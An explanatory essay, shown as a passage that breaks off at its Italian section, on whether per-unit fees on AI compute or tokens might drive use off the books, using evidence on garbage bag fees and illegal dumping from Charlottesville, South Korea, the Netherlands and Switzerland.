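# Per-Unit Fees on AI Compute and Model Access: Do They Drive Use Off the Books, as Bag Fees Drove Illegal Dumping?

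## How a per-unit fee can reward hiding

A per-unit fee, unlike a flat fee, rises with each unit a person or firm uses. Many towns charge households for every bag of rubbish, and electricity companies charge for every kilowatt-hour. Such fees give people a reason to use less, but also a reason to move their use to where nobody counts it.

Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996), in *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, estimated that illegal dumping may account for 28% to 43% of the fall in kerbside rubbish after Charlottesville, Virginia, introduced a bag fee. Lawmakers and researchers now want to charge for artificial intelligence in a similar way. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, describe proposals to tax computing power, energy and tokens, the small pieces of text or data that language models read and write. Such fees might push AI use off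 the books, as bag fees led some households to dump rubbish illegally. How likely that is depends on the payer's alternatives and what each one costs.

### When hiding pays

Anyone facing a per-unit fee can pay it, use less, switch to a lawful substitute that the fee does not cover, or hide their use. A household charged for each bag of rubbish can buy the sticker, buy goods with less packaging, fill the free recycling bin, or leave the bag in somebody else's skip. A firm that owes a fee on tokens could pay it, drop its least valuable AI tasks, move the work to an exempt system, or run it on machines that the tax authority does not know about.

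Hiding beats paying when

fee × quantity > cost of concealment + (chance of detection × penalty)

The left side is what the user saves. The cost of concealment is everything the user spends to hide the units, such as petrol for a night drive or a second set of accounts. The penalty is multiplied by the chance of being caught.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, a review of research on tax evasion, Slemrod (2018) traces the standard model of the evading taxpayer to this idea. The model treats evasion as a gamble. A simplified version adds a private cost of evading, which includes the discomfort of bearing risk. A cautious user will therefore want a gain large enough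 to make up for that discomfort as well.

*Midnight Dumping* (Sigman, 1998) studied reports of dumped motor and industrial oil in the United States and found that dumping responded both to the cost of legal disposal and to the threat of enforcement. State rules that restricted legal disposal led to substantially more dumping. The State of Oregon's *illegal dumping* lists similar causes: rising disposal costs, low fines and a lack of convenient legal alternatives.

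Multiplying the fee by the amount of use somewhat overstates the gain from hiding, because a user who paid the fee would use less. If a firm would drop a tenth of its AI use under the fee, hiding saves it the full fee on the other nine-tenths. It gains less than the fee on the dropped tenth, because the firm would rather give up that use than pay the fee on it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government charges $1 per million tokens on all use of language models, including self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware the user controls instead of buying access from its developer. A firm can hide its use by self-hosting on undeclared servers. This costs $200,000 a year more than buying the same service openly, with $150,000 of the difference going to servers and staff and $50,000 to secrecy. The authority has a 10% chance of finding the servers in any year. If it does, the firm pays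 a total of $1 million.

Hiding thus costs the firm $200,000 plus an expected penalty of $100,000. The fee reaches $300,000 at 300 billion tokens a year. Below that volume the firm does better to pay, and above it the firm does better to hide. The threshold moves when the terms change, one at a time:

| Change to the example | Hiding starts to pay at |
|---|---|
| No change | 300 billion tokens a year |
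| The fee falls to 50 cents per million tokens | 600 billion |
| The chance of detection rises to 40% | 600 billion |
| An exempt substitute costs 40 cents more per million tokens | 750 billion |
| The firm already owns and staffs suitable servers | 150 billion |
| The law exempts self-hosting | Never |

The substitute reduces what the firm can save by hiding. If the firm can lawfully avoid a $1 fee for 40 cents, hiding saves it only 40 cents per million tokens. An exemption for self-hosting removes the reason to hide, because the firm can run the same servers openly for $150,000, without the cost of secrecy or the risk of a penalty. The firm will still leave the taxed service once it uses more than 150 billion tokens a year, and the government will lose the revenue.

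If the penalty is fixed, a large enough user can save money by hiding its use, even if it is caught. A firm using 2 trillion tokens a year would owe $2 million in fees, while hiding would cost it $1.2 million even if the authority caught it every year.

The basic model in Slemrod avoids this by making the penalty proportional to the tax evaded. A caught taxpayer repays the tax plus a surcharge of *s* times the tax, so hiding has a positive expected value only if *p*(1 + *s*) < 1, where *p* is the chance of detection. If the surcharge equals the tax, hiding is no longer profitable on average once the chance of detection reaches 50%, however large the firm. The tax rate does not appear in the inequality because a higher rate raises the gain and the penalty in proportion. The effect of a higher rate on evasion is therefore uncertain, and it may even reduce evasion if the tax makes taxpayers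 poorer and therefore more cautious.

If concealment has a fixed cost, the fee rate again affects whether hiding pays. With the same surcharge and a 10% chance of detection, the hypothetical firm keeps on average 80 cents of every dollar in fees it hides, so hiding pays above 250 billion tokens. Halving the fee doubles that threshold to 500 billion.

The chance of detection also varies. Slemrod points out that it tends to rise with the amount hidden, which works against the largest hiders, and that it differs greatly between kinds of income. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that where the law sets the same sanction for several methods of evasion, many taxpayers choose the one that is hardest to detect. The detection rate that matters for a fee on AI is therefore the rate for the method that is hardest to detect, which may be much lower than the average.

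### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion means escaping a charge unlawfully, by hiding or misreporting the units it applies to. Avoidance means escaping it lawfully, by using less or switching to something the charge does not cover. Slemrod warns that the line between them is often blurry in practice. Both can produce off-ledger use, which is use that appears in no record the charging authority sees. A fall in recorded use after a fee begins is therefore weak evidence of lawbreaking.

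Writing on AI taxes tends to conflate legal avoidance with illegal evasion. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on a token tax, defined as a usage-based surcharge on running a model, applied at the point of sale. One threat they consider is a company that evades the tax by hosting open-source models internally, out of regulators' sight. But if the tax applies only to sales, that company has broken no law, and regulators don't see its tokens because there is no sale to record. The company would be evading the tax if the tax also covered internal use and the company didn't report it.

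In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) likewise use "evasion" for large firms building their own data centres to escape a tax on purchased computing power, although this would be lawful as they describe it. They suggest taxing all data-centre use, including internal use. That would recover revenue, but it would also remove the lawful way to avoid the tax, so a firm that still wanted to escape it would have to hide its use. In the worked example, hiding never becomes worthwhile while the lawful option exists, but without that option it becomes worthwhile at 300 billion tokens.

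Self-hosting also doesn't show that a firm is dodging anything. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026), written by an employee of the software company Confluent, attributes much of the interest in self-hosting to control over data. Healthcare, legal and financial firms often cannot send their data to an outside provider. They would self-host even without a fee, and they already own the servers. If a fee applied to their internal use, they could hide that use by not declaring it, which is why the example's threshold falls to 150 billion for such a firm.

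### What a fee on AI could count

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by running it over large amounts of data. In inference, developers and their customers run the finished model to answer requests. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Sellers of finished models usually bill by the token.

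Some developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the parameters as open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A government could charge a per-unit fee at four points along this chain.

The earliest point at which a fee could be charged is the chip. That fee would rise with the number of AI chips a firm bought, regardless of how heavily it used them. The next is electricity. Faivre and Cen note that utilities already measure it, and that a tax on data-centre power would cover training, inference and a firm's own facilities. But metered power use doesn't show how much went to AI rather than other computing, and a firm could move the work to a place with lower taxes.

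A fee on training runs would be charged per FLOP, but records of FLOPs are poor. Governments already use training compute as a threshold for regulation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Gordon and Patel observe that the fee's base also shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

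A fee on model output would count tokens, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* notes that providers already track and bill. It would not cover the training that produced the model. Irwin and colleagues note that the same sentence also yields different token counts in different models and languages, but they still prefer the token to the FLOP as a unit. In their example, a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOPs, which halves a FLOP tax on the answer but leaves a token tax unchanged. In the terms used above, the developer has lawfully avoided half of the FLOP tax by using less.

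Open-weight models complicate a token fee most, because users can run them without a seller. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports on their use through a gateway run by the company Vercel, which gives developers access to many different models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Those shares imply a price per token about an eighth of that of closed models. A token fee could cover this use, because the gateway records open-weight tokens just as it records any others. Open-weight use is missing from a seller's records only when users host the models themselves, and the Vercel figures don't measure how often that happens.

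Price alone does not determine what people choose, either. In earlier data from OpenRouter, another platform of this kind, closed models accounted for nearly 80% of tokens, although MIT Sloan reports that open models offered about 90% of their performance at far lower cost. If most users stayed with closed models despite that price gap, a small fee might not move many of them to lawful substitutes, let alone to secret servers.

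A firm's incentive to hide its use also depends on how much it uses. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2%. If cheaper tokens lead firms to use many more of them, more firms will save money by hiding their use, even if the per-unit fee stays the same.

### Where the comparison with rubbish is weak

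Most of the people who dumped rubbish to escape a bag fee were householders, while the heaviest users of AI are likely to be firms. Slemrod thinks the deterrence model naturally fits individuals and small businesses, but he is less sure about big companies. Shareholders in a large public company might want it to take any gamble with a positive expected value, which would make it more willing to evade a fee than a risk-averse householder. But such a company also has a reputation to lose. Slemrod cites evidence that share prices fall, on average, when news breaks that a firm was involved in tax shelters, and that retailers' shares tend to fall further. Scale also favours hiding, because a household saves little on each bag it dumps, while a firm may owe enough to cover a large fixed cost of concealment.

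Billing makes purchased model access harder to hide, because the company selling it counts every token in order to charge for it, whereas nobody counts a household's rubbish until the household puts it out. Slemrod puts the chance of detecting wages that a worker leaves off a tax return close to one in most countries, because employers report them, and the chance of detecting unreported self-employment income much lower. A firm that buys tokens from a provider who reports its sales would be in a similar position to the wage earner, while a self-hosting firm would be closer to the self-employed.

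Metering may, however, only shift the incentive to misreport from the buyer to the provider. Irwin and colleagues describe a profit-maximising AI company that overcharges its customers while telling the authorities that it sold fewer tokens.

A household can dump a bag of rubbish with a car and ten minutes, and leaves no invoice. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1993), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, observe that governments cannot tax dumping directly because it is not a market activity. Once they account for dumping, the best fee for rubbish collection can become a subsidy. Hidden AI use, by contrast, requires chips and electricity that somebody sells, so an authority can also look for it through those sales.

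Hardware is expensive as well. Faivre and Cen suggest that under a low enough tax, companies that merely use AI as a tool are unlikely to develop their own from scratch. That is plausible, but a company could download an open-weight model instead. It would still need servers and staff, and their cost may be enough to keep a firm that has neither from hiding its use. Cost is much less of a barrier for a bank or hospital that already runs its own models.

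## Charlottesville, 1992: an 80-cent sticker on every bag

A study of 75 households produced the estimate that illegal dumping explains 28% to 43% of Charlottesville's missing rubbish. Charlottesville, a university town of about 40,000 people at the time, used to pay for rubbish collection out of taxes, so an extra bag cost a household nothing. From 1 July 1992 the city required an 80-cent sticker on every 32-gallon bag or can (about 120 litres) and a 40-cent sticker on a bag half that size. Collectors did not take anything without a sticker. Kerbside recycling, introduced in November 1991, stayed free and voluntary.

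### What changed at the kerb

The council approved the fee in December 1991, which left time to measure what households threw away before it took effect. For *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection*, Fullerton and Kinnaman (1994) picked streets across the city and wrote to 400 households, of which 97 agreed to take part and 75 had complete data. The researchers weighed each household's rubbish and recycling every week for four weeks in late May and early June, and for another four weeks in September. They then sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how the household had responded to the fee.

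Most earlier studies had used either figures for whole towns, which can mix household and commercial waste, or people's own reports. Weighing the bags avoided both problems.

| Per person per week | Before the fee | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of rubbish | 10.89 lb | 9.37 lb | −14% |
| Volume of rubbish | 0.73 containers | 0.46 containers | −37% |
| Weight per container | 14.79 lb | 19.48 lb | +32% |
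| Weight of recycling | 3.69 lb | 4.27 lb | +16% |

Volume fell much further than weight because people packed more into each bag. People had done the same when Seattle began charging by volume, and the habit became known as the "Seattle Stomp". Packing bags tighter saves the household money but doesn't help the city, because its trucks compact the rubbish anyway and its landfill costs depend on weight. Households that said they had not tried to reduce their rubbish set out almost the same weight as before, but used a quarter of a container less per person.

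Stomping trash into fewer bags is a lawful way to avoid the fee. The household buys fewer stickers but throws away almost as much trash. Charging by weight would remove that saving, but it requires scales on the trucks. A pilot project in Seattle found the running costs manageable, although the scales were not accurate enough to meet federal standards.

Fullerton and Kinnaman had no comparison town without a fee, and their two measuring periods fell in different seasons. Over the previous five years, people across the city had thrown out 0.88 pounds a week more in June than in September. The researchers did not correct for this because their sample excluded students and garden waste, which could explain much of the difference. If the sampled households' waste normally fell by the same percentage as the city's between June and September, the season would account for about a quarter of a pound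 of the 1.52-pound fall.

The increase in recycling does not appear in the city's own figures either. Across Charlottesville, recycling fell from 2.74 to 2.46 pounds per person per week because people recycled less newspaper, which local waste officials could not explain.

### From missing rubbish to dumped rubbish

The researchers inferred dumping from the questionnaire and the weighing together, without seeing anyone do it. In the questionnaire, they asked how the household had reduced its rubbish and offered five answers: it had not tried to, had recycled more, had composted more, had bought goods with less packaging, or had used "other" means. They did not ask about dumping outright, since few people would admit to it. The named answers seemed to cover the legal methods, so the researchers took "other" to mean burning, littering or using a commercial dumpster.

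About one household in nine ticked "other". Some may have had an innocent explanation, such as a kitchen waste disposal unit. Fullerton and Kinnaman therefore suspected a household only if it had also set out no rubbish during the four weeks in September. They reasoned that anyone who bothers to carry rubbish to a dumpster will probably take the whole week's worth. Four households met both tests.

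The estimate then follows in three steps:

1. For the four households, the researchers took the weight of rubbish before the fee and subtracted the increase in recycling and an estimate of extra composting. This left an average of 13.38 pounds per person per week.
2. Spread over all 208 people in the sample, that came to 0.42 pounds per person per week.
3. The average person's rubbish had fallen by 1.52 pounds, and 0.42 is 28% of 1.52.

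Extra recycling explained another 38% of the fall. The remaining 34% could be composting, less packaging, trips to recycling centres or more dumping.

The 28% is a share of a small reduction. The 0.42 pounds is about 4% of all the rubbish people set out before the fee.

The 43% figure counts every household that set out no rubbish in September and was not on holiday, whether or not it had ticked "other" on the questionnaire. These seven households had averaged 11.26 pounds per person per week. On this measure, dumping comes to about 6% of the original rubbish.

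The true figure could lie outside the range. A household that dumped one bag in three and put stickers on the other two would not count under either measure. But some of the seven may have eliminated their garbage by recycling and composting. The published article calls both figures "indirect measures".

### How reliable the estimate is

With only 4 households out of 75, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1.5% to 13% of households, even before allowing for doubt about what the four actually did. Dividing the sample's total by the average per dumper suggests that the four households held only six or seven people. If one of the four households had an innocent explanation, the 28% would fall to about 21%.

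The sample was also unrepresentative. The researchers left out flats, townhouses and the streets near the university. The remaining households had a mean income of $46,267, compared with $33,729 for the city, and 85% owned their homes, compared with 42% citywide. All of them had agreed to have their rubbish weighed. Fullerton and Kinnaman warn that people who dump may have refused to take part or failed to return the questionnaire, in which case the estimate is too low.

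Some of the estimated dumping may also be legal avoidance, because the study could not distinguish the two. A person who puts a bag in an employer's dumpster with permission has broken no law and may do little harm, while someone who throws the same bag into a ditch or burns it in the garden may do a good deal. The study's abstract uses the more cautious phrase "illegal -- or at least suspicious -- disposal".

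The small savings suggest that convenience played a part. By the study's figures, each of the four households got rid of about 22 pounds a week, and a container held about 19 pounds once people started stomping. Dumping saved a household roughly a dollar a week. That would hardly pay for a special drive into the countryside, but it could be reason enough to use a dumpster at work or on the way to the shops.

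Other evidence from the area shows that some dumping did occur:

- Major department stores put locks on their dumpsters to keep residents' rubbish out.
- The University of Virginia's recycling coordinator knew of many private reports of people using the university's dumpsters, and the county school system found unidentified rubbish in its own.
- A court convicted one person who went on using a commercial dumpster after a warning.
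- Some 40% of the surveyed households had noticed more litter since the fee began, although only 16% had noticed a lot more.

None of this measures how much rubbish people dumped, and some of the dumping may have had causes other than the fee. In October 1993 a local newspaper reported increased dumping at more than 30 sites around the county. But *Communities Form Strategies Against Illegal Dumping* (Slovin, 1995) reports that the materials most often found at illegal sites are building debris, bulky goods such as old appliances, and garden waste. A fee on household bags gives people little reason to dump those.

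The city's total tonnage is another check, because it included rubbish from commercial dumpsters. A bag moved from the kerb to a shop's bin would still be in the count. After adjustment for the season, the total fell by 2.59 pounds per person per week, more than the fall in the sample, so there is no sign that the missing rubbish had moved to commercial bins. This is weak evidence, because the total was more than three times what the sampled households set out per person, and a change in business waste could have hidden any effect of dumping.

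### Reports from other towns

Towns that charged by the bag differed widely in how much illegal dumping they reported. Fullerton and Kinnaman cite a 1991 survey in which Daniel Blume interviewed officials from 14 such communities. Four reported significant problems with dumping, four reported minor ones and six reported none of significance. Blume could not explain the differences, even after considering the price of collection.

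A larger survey gave the optimists more support. Canterbury (1998), of the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports on research that the agency funded at Duke University. Among 212 communities with pay-as-you-throw (charging households for waste by the bag, bin or kilogram), 48% had seen no change in illegal dumping, 19% had seen an increase and 6% a decrease. The other 27% did not track dumping or had no information available. Among communities with an answer, about one in four reported an increase. Slovin likewise describes a Seattle consultancy's study in which more than 100 communities and waste haulers called dumping a temporary problem that they had been able to handle.

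These surveys mostly record officials' impressions. An official who championed a fee may be slow to notice its side effects, and nobody reports a bag left in an office dumpster. *The Economics of Residential Solid Waste Management* (Kinnaman and Fullerton, 1999) cites a less reassuring survey of households around Ithaca, New York, in which 51% reported an increase in dumping, most commonly in commercial dumpsters. A fifth of the households admitted to burning rubbish, but the survey could not establish whether the fee was the reason.

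The same review lists four studies that found more dumping, including its authors' own, and five that found little change. It notes that the available data rarely allow a direct comparison of dumping before and after a fee. The Charlottesville estimate became prominent partly because few other studies had measured how much dumping increased.

The 28% figure also depends on how much a fee reduces rubbish overall. Jofre-Monseny (2024), in *Landfill tax and recycling*, places the Charlottesville study among early work that found modest effects on household waste, and notes that more recent studies have found larger ones. If a fee cuts rubbish by far more than 14%, the same 0.42 pounds of dumping would be a much smaller share of the reduction.

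Towns choose whether to charge by the bag, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their waste. Kinnaman and Fullerton (1997) corrected for this choice in *Garbage and Recycling in Communities with Curbside Recycling and Unit-Based Pricing*, using data from across the United States. The estimated effect of the fee on rubbish grew, while its effect on recycling was no longer statistically significant. If rubbish falls further and recycling hardly rises, more of the reduction is unexplained. Households may be composting or buying less, but they may also be dumping.

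### Paying for the first bag in advance

Some towns tried to discourage dumping by making every household pay for one bag a week, through a flat annual fee or property taxes. Households bought stickers only for additional bags, so they saved no money by dumping the first one.

Fullerton and Kinnaman calculated what such a minimum would have done in Charlottesville. They assumed that households dumping all their rubbish would put one bag at the kerb and dump only the excess, and that households already setting out a bag or less would stop responding to the fee.

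| Pounds per person per week | Sticker on every bag | First bag prepaid |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Fall in rubbish at the kerb | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| Increase in recycling | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Dumping falls by 83%, because the four households had little more than one full bag a week to get rid of. It might stop altogether, since the money they could still save by dumping would hardly be worth the effort. But 32.6% of the sampled households had produced no more than one bag a week before the fee began, and under the minimum they would have no financial reason to cut their rubbish further.

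The reduction at the kerb shrinks by almost a third, mostly because dumped rubbish comes back into the bin. With dumping subtracted from both columns, the real reduction falls from 1.10 to 0.97 pounds, or about 12%. On these figures, the minimum removes most of the dumping and loses little of the real reduction in waste.

This is a calculation from the behaviour of four households, and Charlottesville did not test it during the study. Experience in Illinois gives it some support. Slovin reports that haulers there had problems with illegal dumping when customers could opt out of service entirely, but that charging by volume had little or no effect on dumping once the haulers required a minimum level of service.

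### Whether the fee was worth its cost

Fullerton and Kinnaman also asked whether the sticker scheme's benefits exceeded the cost of running it. They used an earlier estimate that collecting and disposing of one more bag cost society $1.03. While collection was free, households set out some bags even though having them collected was worth less than that to them. The benefit of the fee is the saving on those bags minus what their collection had been worth to the households, which came to $3.14 per person per year.

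Dumping reduces the benefit of the sticker fee. The researchers assumed that dumpers used commercial dumpsters, so the rubbish still went to landfill and dumping it there saved society nothing. They left out the cost of cleaning up roadsides and woods, and including it would make the result worse. They could not measure the cost of administration and enforcement, so they tried several estimates, each a share of the sticker price.

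| Dollars per person per year | Benefit | Costs at 5% of sticker price | Costs at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on every bag, no dumping | 3.14 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Sticker on every bag, four households dumping | 2.19 | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| Sticker on every bag, seven households dumping | 1.74 | 1.41 | 2.82 |
| First bag prepaid, no dumping | 2.49 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| First bag prepaid, four households dumping | 2.33 | 1.37 | 2.74 |
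| First bag prepaid, seven households dumping | 1.90 | 1.40 | 2.80 |

When its costs are 10% of the sticker price, the ordinary sticker scheme still has a net benefit if nobody dumps, but not at either estimated level of dumping. The prepaid bag gives a smaller benefit than the ordinary scheme if nobody dumps, but a slightly larger one if people do.

The actual costs seem to have been higher than 10%. In a 1996 summary of this research, Kinnaman calculated that the $3.14 benefit would disappear if the scheme cost more than 13 cents a bag, about 16% of the sticker price. The city had twice paid its printer at least that much per sticker, and it also employed two part-time staff to run the scheme. Kinnaman concluded that it was "not evident" that the fee benefited Charlottesville.

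Kinnaman later made the same argument about the United States as a whole. Two Dutch economists, Dijkgraaf and Gradus (2008), objected in *Per-Unit Garbage Charges* that Kinnaman had understated the cost of waste disposal, and they put the gain at $56 or more per household per year. Kinnaman replied that they had misread part of the calculation. Kinnaman put the net benefit at $3 to $4 per household per year for American towns that used landfill, and $23 to $28 at Dutch disposal costs. These figures subtract $10.22 per household for administration but nothing for dumping. Even modest dumping could therefore cancel the gain where landfill is cheap, though it would take more where disposal is expensive.

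Charlottesville still uses stickers. The City of Charlottesville's *Individual Trash Decals* lists a price of $2.10 for a 32-gallon bag, unchanged since July 2004, and a limit of 50 pounds a bag, which also restricts how much rubbish residents can stomp into one. Residents can instead buy an annual permit for a container. The City of Charlottesville's *Annual Trash Decals* prices the 32-gallon permit at $94.50, the same as 45 stickers, so a household that fills its bin nearly every week pays less with the permit. It also pays nothing extra for rubbish that fits in the bin, so it has no reason to dump it. The charges still don't cover the full cost of the refuse programme, according to Information Charlottesville's *Charlottesville seeks review of solid waste services in advance of FY26 budget* (2024), and in September 2024 the city began looking for a consultant to propose new rates.

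## Bag fees in South Korea, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Italy

The estimate that dumping explained 28% of the fall in rubbish came from one small sample in Charlottesville. Economists have since studied bag fees across whole provinces and countries. In the Netherlands, Switzerland and Italy, they found large falls in unsorted waste and little sign that residents dumped it or carried it to neighbouring towns, although they seldom measured dumping directly. In South Korea, reports of dumping rose as bags became more expensive.

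### South Korea's national fee

South Korea replaced flat waste charges with a nationwide bag fee in 1995. Households, offices and small businesses had to put their rubbish in special bags, which about 100,000 shops sold at prices set by each municipality, according to the Korea Environmental Policy Bulletin's official account, *Volume-Based Waste Fee System* (2003). Municipalities collected paper, glass, metal and plastic for free if residents separated them, and sold stickers for discarding furniture and appliances.

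In South Korea, anyone who failed to use the special bags, dumped rubbish or burned it faced a fine of up to 1 million won (about $910). A 20-litre bag cost an average of 378 won (34 cents) in 2001, so the maximum fine was about 2,600 times the price of a bag. Municipalities appointed members of environmental and citizens' groups as monitors and employed specialists for longer surveillance. From 2000, they also paid informants up to 80% of the fine.

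| Year | Waste (tonnes a day) | Of which recycled | Recorded violations | Average 20-litre bag (won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58,118 | 8,927 | – | – |
| 1995 | 47,774 | 11,306 | 1,091,849 | 223 |
| 1996 | 49,925 | 13,085 | 546,901 | 246 |
| 1997 | 47,895 | 13,907 | 638,660 | 290 |
| 1998 | 44,583 | 15,566 | 549,277 | 304 |
| 1999 | 45,614 | 17,394 | 579,021 | 324 |
| 2000 | 46,438 | 19,167 | 364,855 | 324 |
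| 2001 | 48,499 | 20,922 | – | 378 |

In the first year of South Korea's bag fees, unrecycled waste fell by 12,723 tonnes a day, or 26%. Extra recycling accounted for less than a fifth of that drop. By 2001 the drop had grown to 21,614 tonnes a day, and recycling accounted for more than half of it. The rest was waste that Koreans either stopped producing or got rid of where nobody weighed it.

The fee may not have caused all of the fall. It began everywhere at once, which left no region without the fee for comparison, and waste was already shrinking. The Korea Environmental Policy Bulletin reports a drop from 92,246 tonnes a day in 1991 to 58,118 in 1994, although it describes the early 1990s as a time of rapid growth in waste.

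Officials recorded more than a million violations in 1995, about one for every 41 residents, and half as many the next year. They imposed fines in only 7% of the 1995 cases and settled the others by educating the offender or delaying collection of the waste. Officials can delay collection only if the waste was left out to be collected, so many of these cases probably involved waste left at the kerb in the wrong bag rather than dumped elsewhere.

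If each violation involved 5 kilograms of waste, the 1995 total would be only 15 tonnes a day. Dumping on the Charlottesville scale would have been about 3,600 tonnes a day, which would mean officials caught only one case in 240. That is possible if people burned rubbish in farmyards or dropped it in remote valleys, so the count doesn't show how much Koreans dumped.

The Korea Environmental Policy Bulletin calls illegal dumping one of the biggest challenges for the fee, especially in the countryside, where houses are far apart and monitoring is expensive. In July 2002 the government introduced village-level billing for small rural settlements. Residents take their rubbish to shared bins, the municipality bills the village, and the households split the bill equally. In a village of 40 households, a household saves only a fortieth of the cost of collecting a bag, whether it dumps the bag illegally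 or avoids producing it, so the scheme also removes most of the incentive to reduce waste.

### Dearer bags and more reports of dumping

*Unit pricing of municipal solid waste and illegal dumping* (Kim, Chang and Kelleher, 2008) counted the dumping incidents that civilians reported to local governments in 16 Korean provinces from 2001 to 2003. A 1% increase in the price of a bag led to a 3% increase in reports. The fixed-effects model compares each province with itself in other years, so lasting differences between provinces, such as how rural they are, do not explain the result.

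The number of reports, however, doesn't show how much waste was dumped, because a report can concern one bag or a truckload. It also depends on how often people notice dumping and report it, not only on how often it happens. Rewards for informants had begun only in 2000, and the habit of reporting may still have been spreading. If provinces that raised their prices also publicised the rewards or recruited more monitors, reports could have risen without any extra dumping. A 3% increase could also mean 3 more incidents or 3,000, depending on the starting number.

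The ratio also fits the earlier national record badly. The average bag price rose by 45% between 1995 and 2000. If each 1% increase had brought 3% more violations, recorded cases would have tripled, but they fell by two-thirds. The official record may count different things from the civilian reports, and Koreans had had five years to learn the rules by 2000, but something other than price must have dominated the trend.

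Kim and colleagues conclude that governments should reconsider charging households more, and that compensation for recycling reduces dumping more than the threat of enforcement does. Dijkgraaf and Gradus (2003), in *Cost Savings of Unit-Based Pricing of Household Waste*, cite another study of Korea, by Hong (1999), that found substantial dumping after the fee began.

### The Netherlands: did waste move next door?

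Dutch municipalities decide whether to charge for garbage by the unit. Some charge by weight, some by the bag, and others each time a truck empties the bin. *Effects of Unit-Based Garbage Pricing* (Allers and Hoeben, 2009) uses ten years of data on fees and waste quantities from all 458 municipalities to compare changes over time in places with and without unit-based fees.

The study estimated that a fee of one euro per kilogram would cut unsorted waste by 262 kilograms per person per year. At the average fee of 18 cents, the estimated reduction is about 47 kilograms, a fifth of what the average Dutch resident threw out. Ignoring lasting differences between municipalities made the estimate 65% larger, so earlier studies that only compared towns may have credited fees with differences that already existed.

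A household near a municipal border can avoid the fee by putting its bags out in a town that does not charge, or by filling a relative's bin. Economists call this waste tourism. Allers and Hoeben looked for it in densely populated municipalities, which rarely charged by the unit although their suburbs often did. If suburban residents had brought their rubbish into town, waste there should have risen with the suburbs' fees, but the estimated effect was close to zero.

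They report no evidence of illegal dumping either, but they had no direct measure of it. Their data do not cover dumping, burning or home composting.

Dijkgraaf and Gradus had studied Dutch fees earlier, using data for 1998 to 2000. They found that bag fees cut unsorted waste by 51% and raised the collection of glass, paper and textiles by 21%. They adjusted for differences between provinces but not between municipalities, which may explain why the effects they found are larger.

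Dijkgraaf and Gradus tested for waste tourism with an index that rose with the number, size and nearness of charging municipalities within 50 kilometres. They mostly found no effect. Towns near municipalities that charged by weight collected 0.6% more unsorted waste, which Dijkgraaf and Gradus considered unimportant. But only about 2% of municipalities charged by weight, and halving their waste would lower the average across all municipalities by only 1%, so a 0.6% rise elsewhere is not small by comparison. The rise is probably noise, since towns near municipalities that charged per emptying collected slightly less waste, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a good deal of waste tourism.

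Dijkgraaf and Gradus cite an estimate by Oostzaan, a small Dutch municipality that began charging for waste by weight in 1993, that residents took 4% to 5% of their waste to surrounding municipalities, which accounted for 13% to 17% of the reduction in waste collected in the town. They describe illegal dumping there as virtually non-existent.

Tests on neighbouring towns could easily miss an amount like that. If 10,000 residents each carried 20 kilograms of waste a year into towns with 100,000 people in total, waste in those towns would rise by 2 kilograms per person. That is less than 1% of the Dutch average, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation from year to year.

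Dijkgraaf and Gradus also asked how harmful dumping would have to be to make the fees a mistake. They assumed that 28% of the reduction in collected waste under weight charging was dumped, as in Charlottesville, and that the share was smaller under the weaker schemes. On these assumptions, charging by weight was better than a flat fee unless each dumped tonne cost society more than about €750, roughly four times the cost of collecting and treating a tonne properly.

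### Vaud: a fee imposed by a court

Municipalities that choose to adopt a fee may be the ones where residents are least inclined to dump. Vaud, a canton in western Switzerland, can help test this because many of its municipalities adopted the fee only when they were required to. In July 2011 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ordered all municipalities in the canton to charge for waste by quantity from January 2013.

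Carattini, Baranzini and Lalive (2016), in *Is Taxing Waste a Waste of Time?*, compared 158 municipalities that introduced a bag fee on that date with 58 that already had one. Waste in the two groups had followed parallel trends since 2008. Under the new fee of 2 francs per 35-litre bag, unsorted waste fell by about 80 kilograms per person per year, or 40%. The fall did not depend significantly on how many residents voted for green parties, so the fee did not affect only committed environmentalists.

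They also interviewed 193 households before and after the change. The volume of rubbish these households reported also fell by about 40%. The share recycling aluminium rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share sorting organic waste by about 14.

The neighbouring canton of Geneva had no bag fee, so Vaud's residents could take their rubbish there. If they did, waste per person should have risen towards the border on the Geneva side and fallen towards it on the Vaud side. The graph seemed to show some of this pattern, but neither slope was statistically significant. Commuters who left bags at work in the city of Geneva would have been even harder to detect, because their rubbish would have mixed with that of a large population.

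Carattini and colleagues did not measure dumping. In a footnote, they say only that there is little evidence of widespread illegal practices. They add that local practitioners had noticed more foreign material in the organic waste and blamed inexperience rather than cheating. Whatever the motive, some waste that should have gone into paid bags went into the free organic bins.

### Italy: less unsorted waste, but where did it go?

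Three Italian studies find that pay-as-you-throw sharply reduced unsorted waste. They disagree on whether people sorted more as a result.

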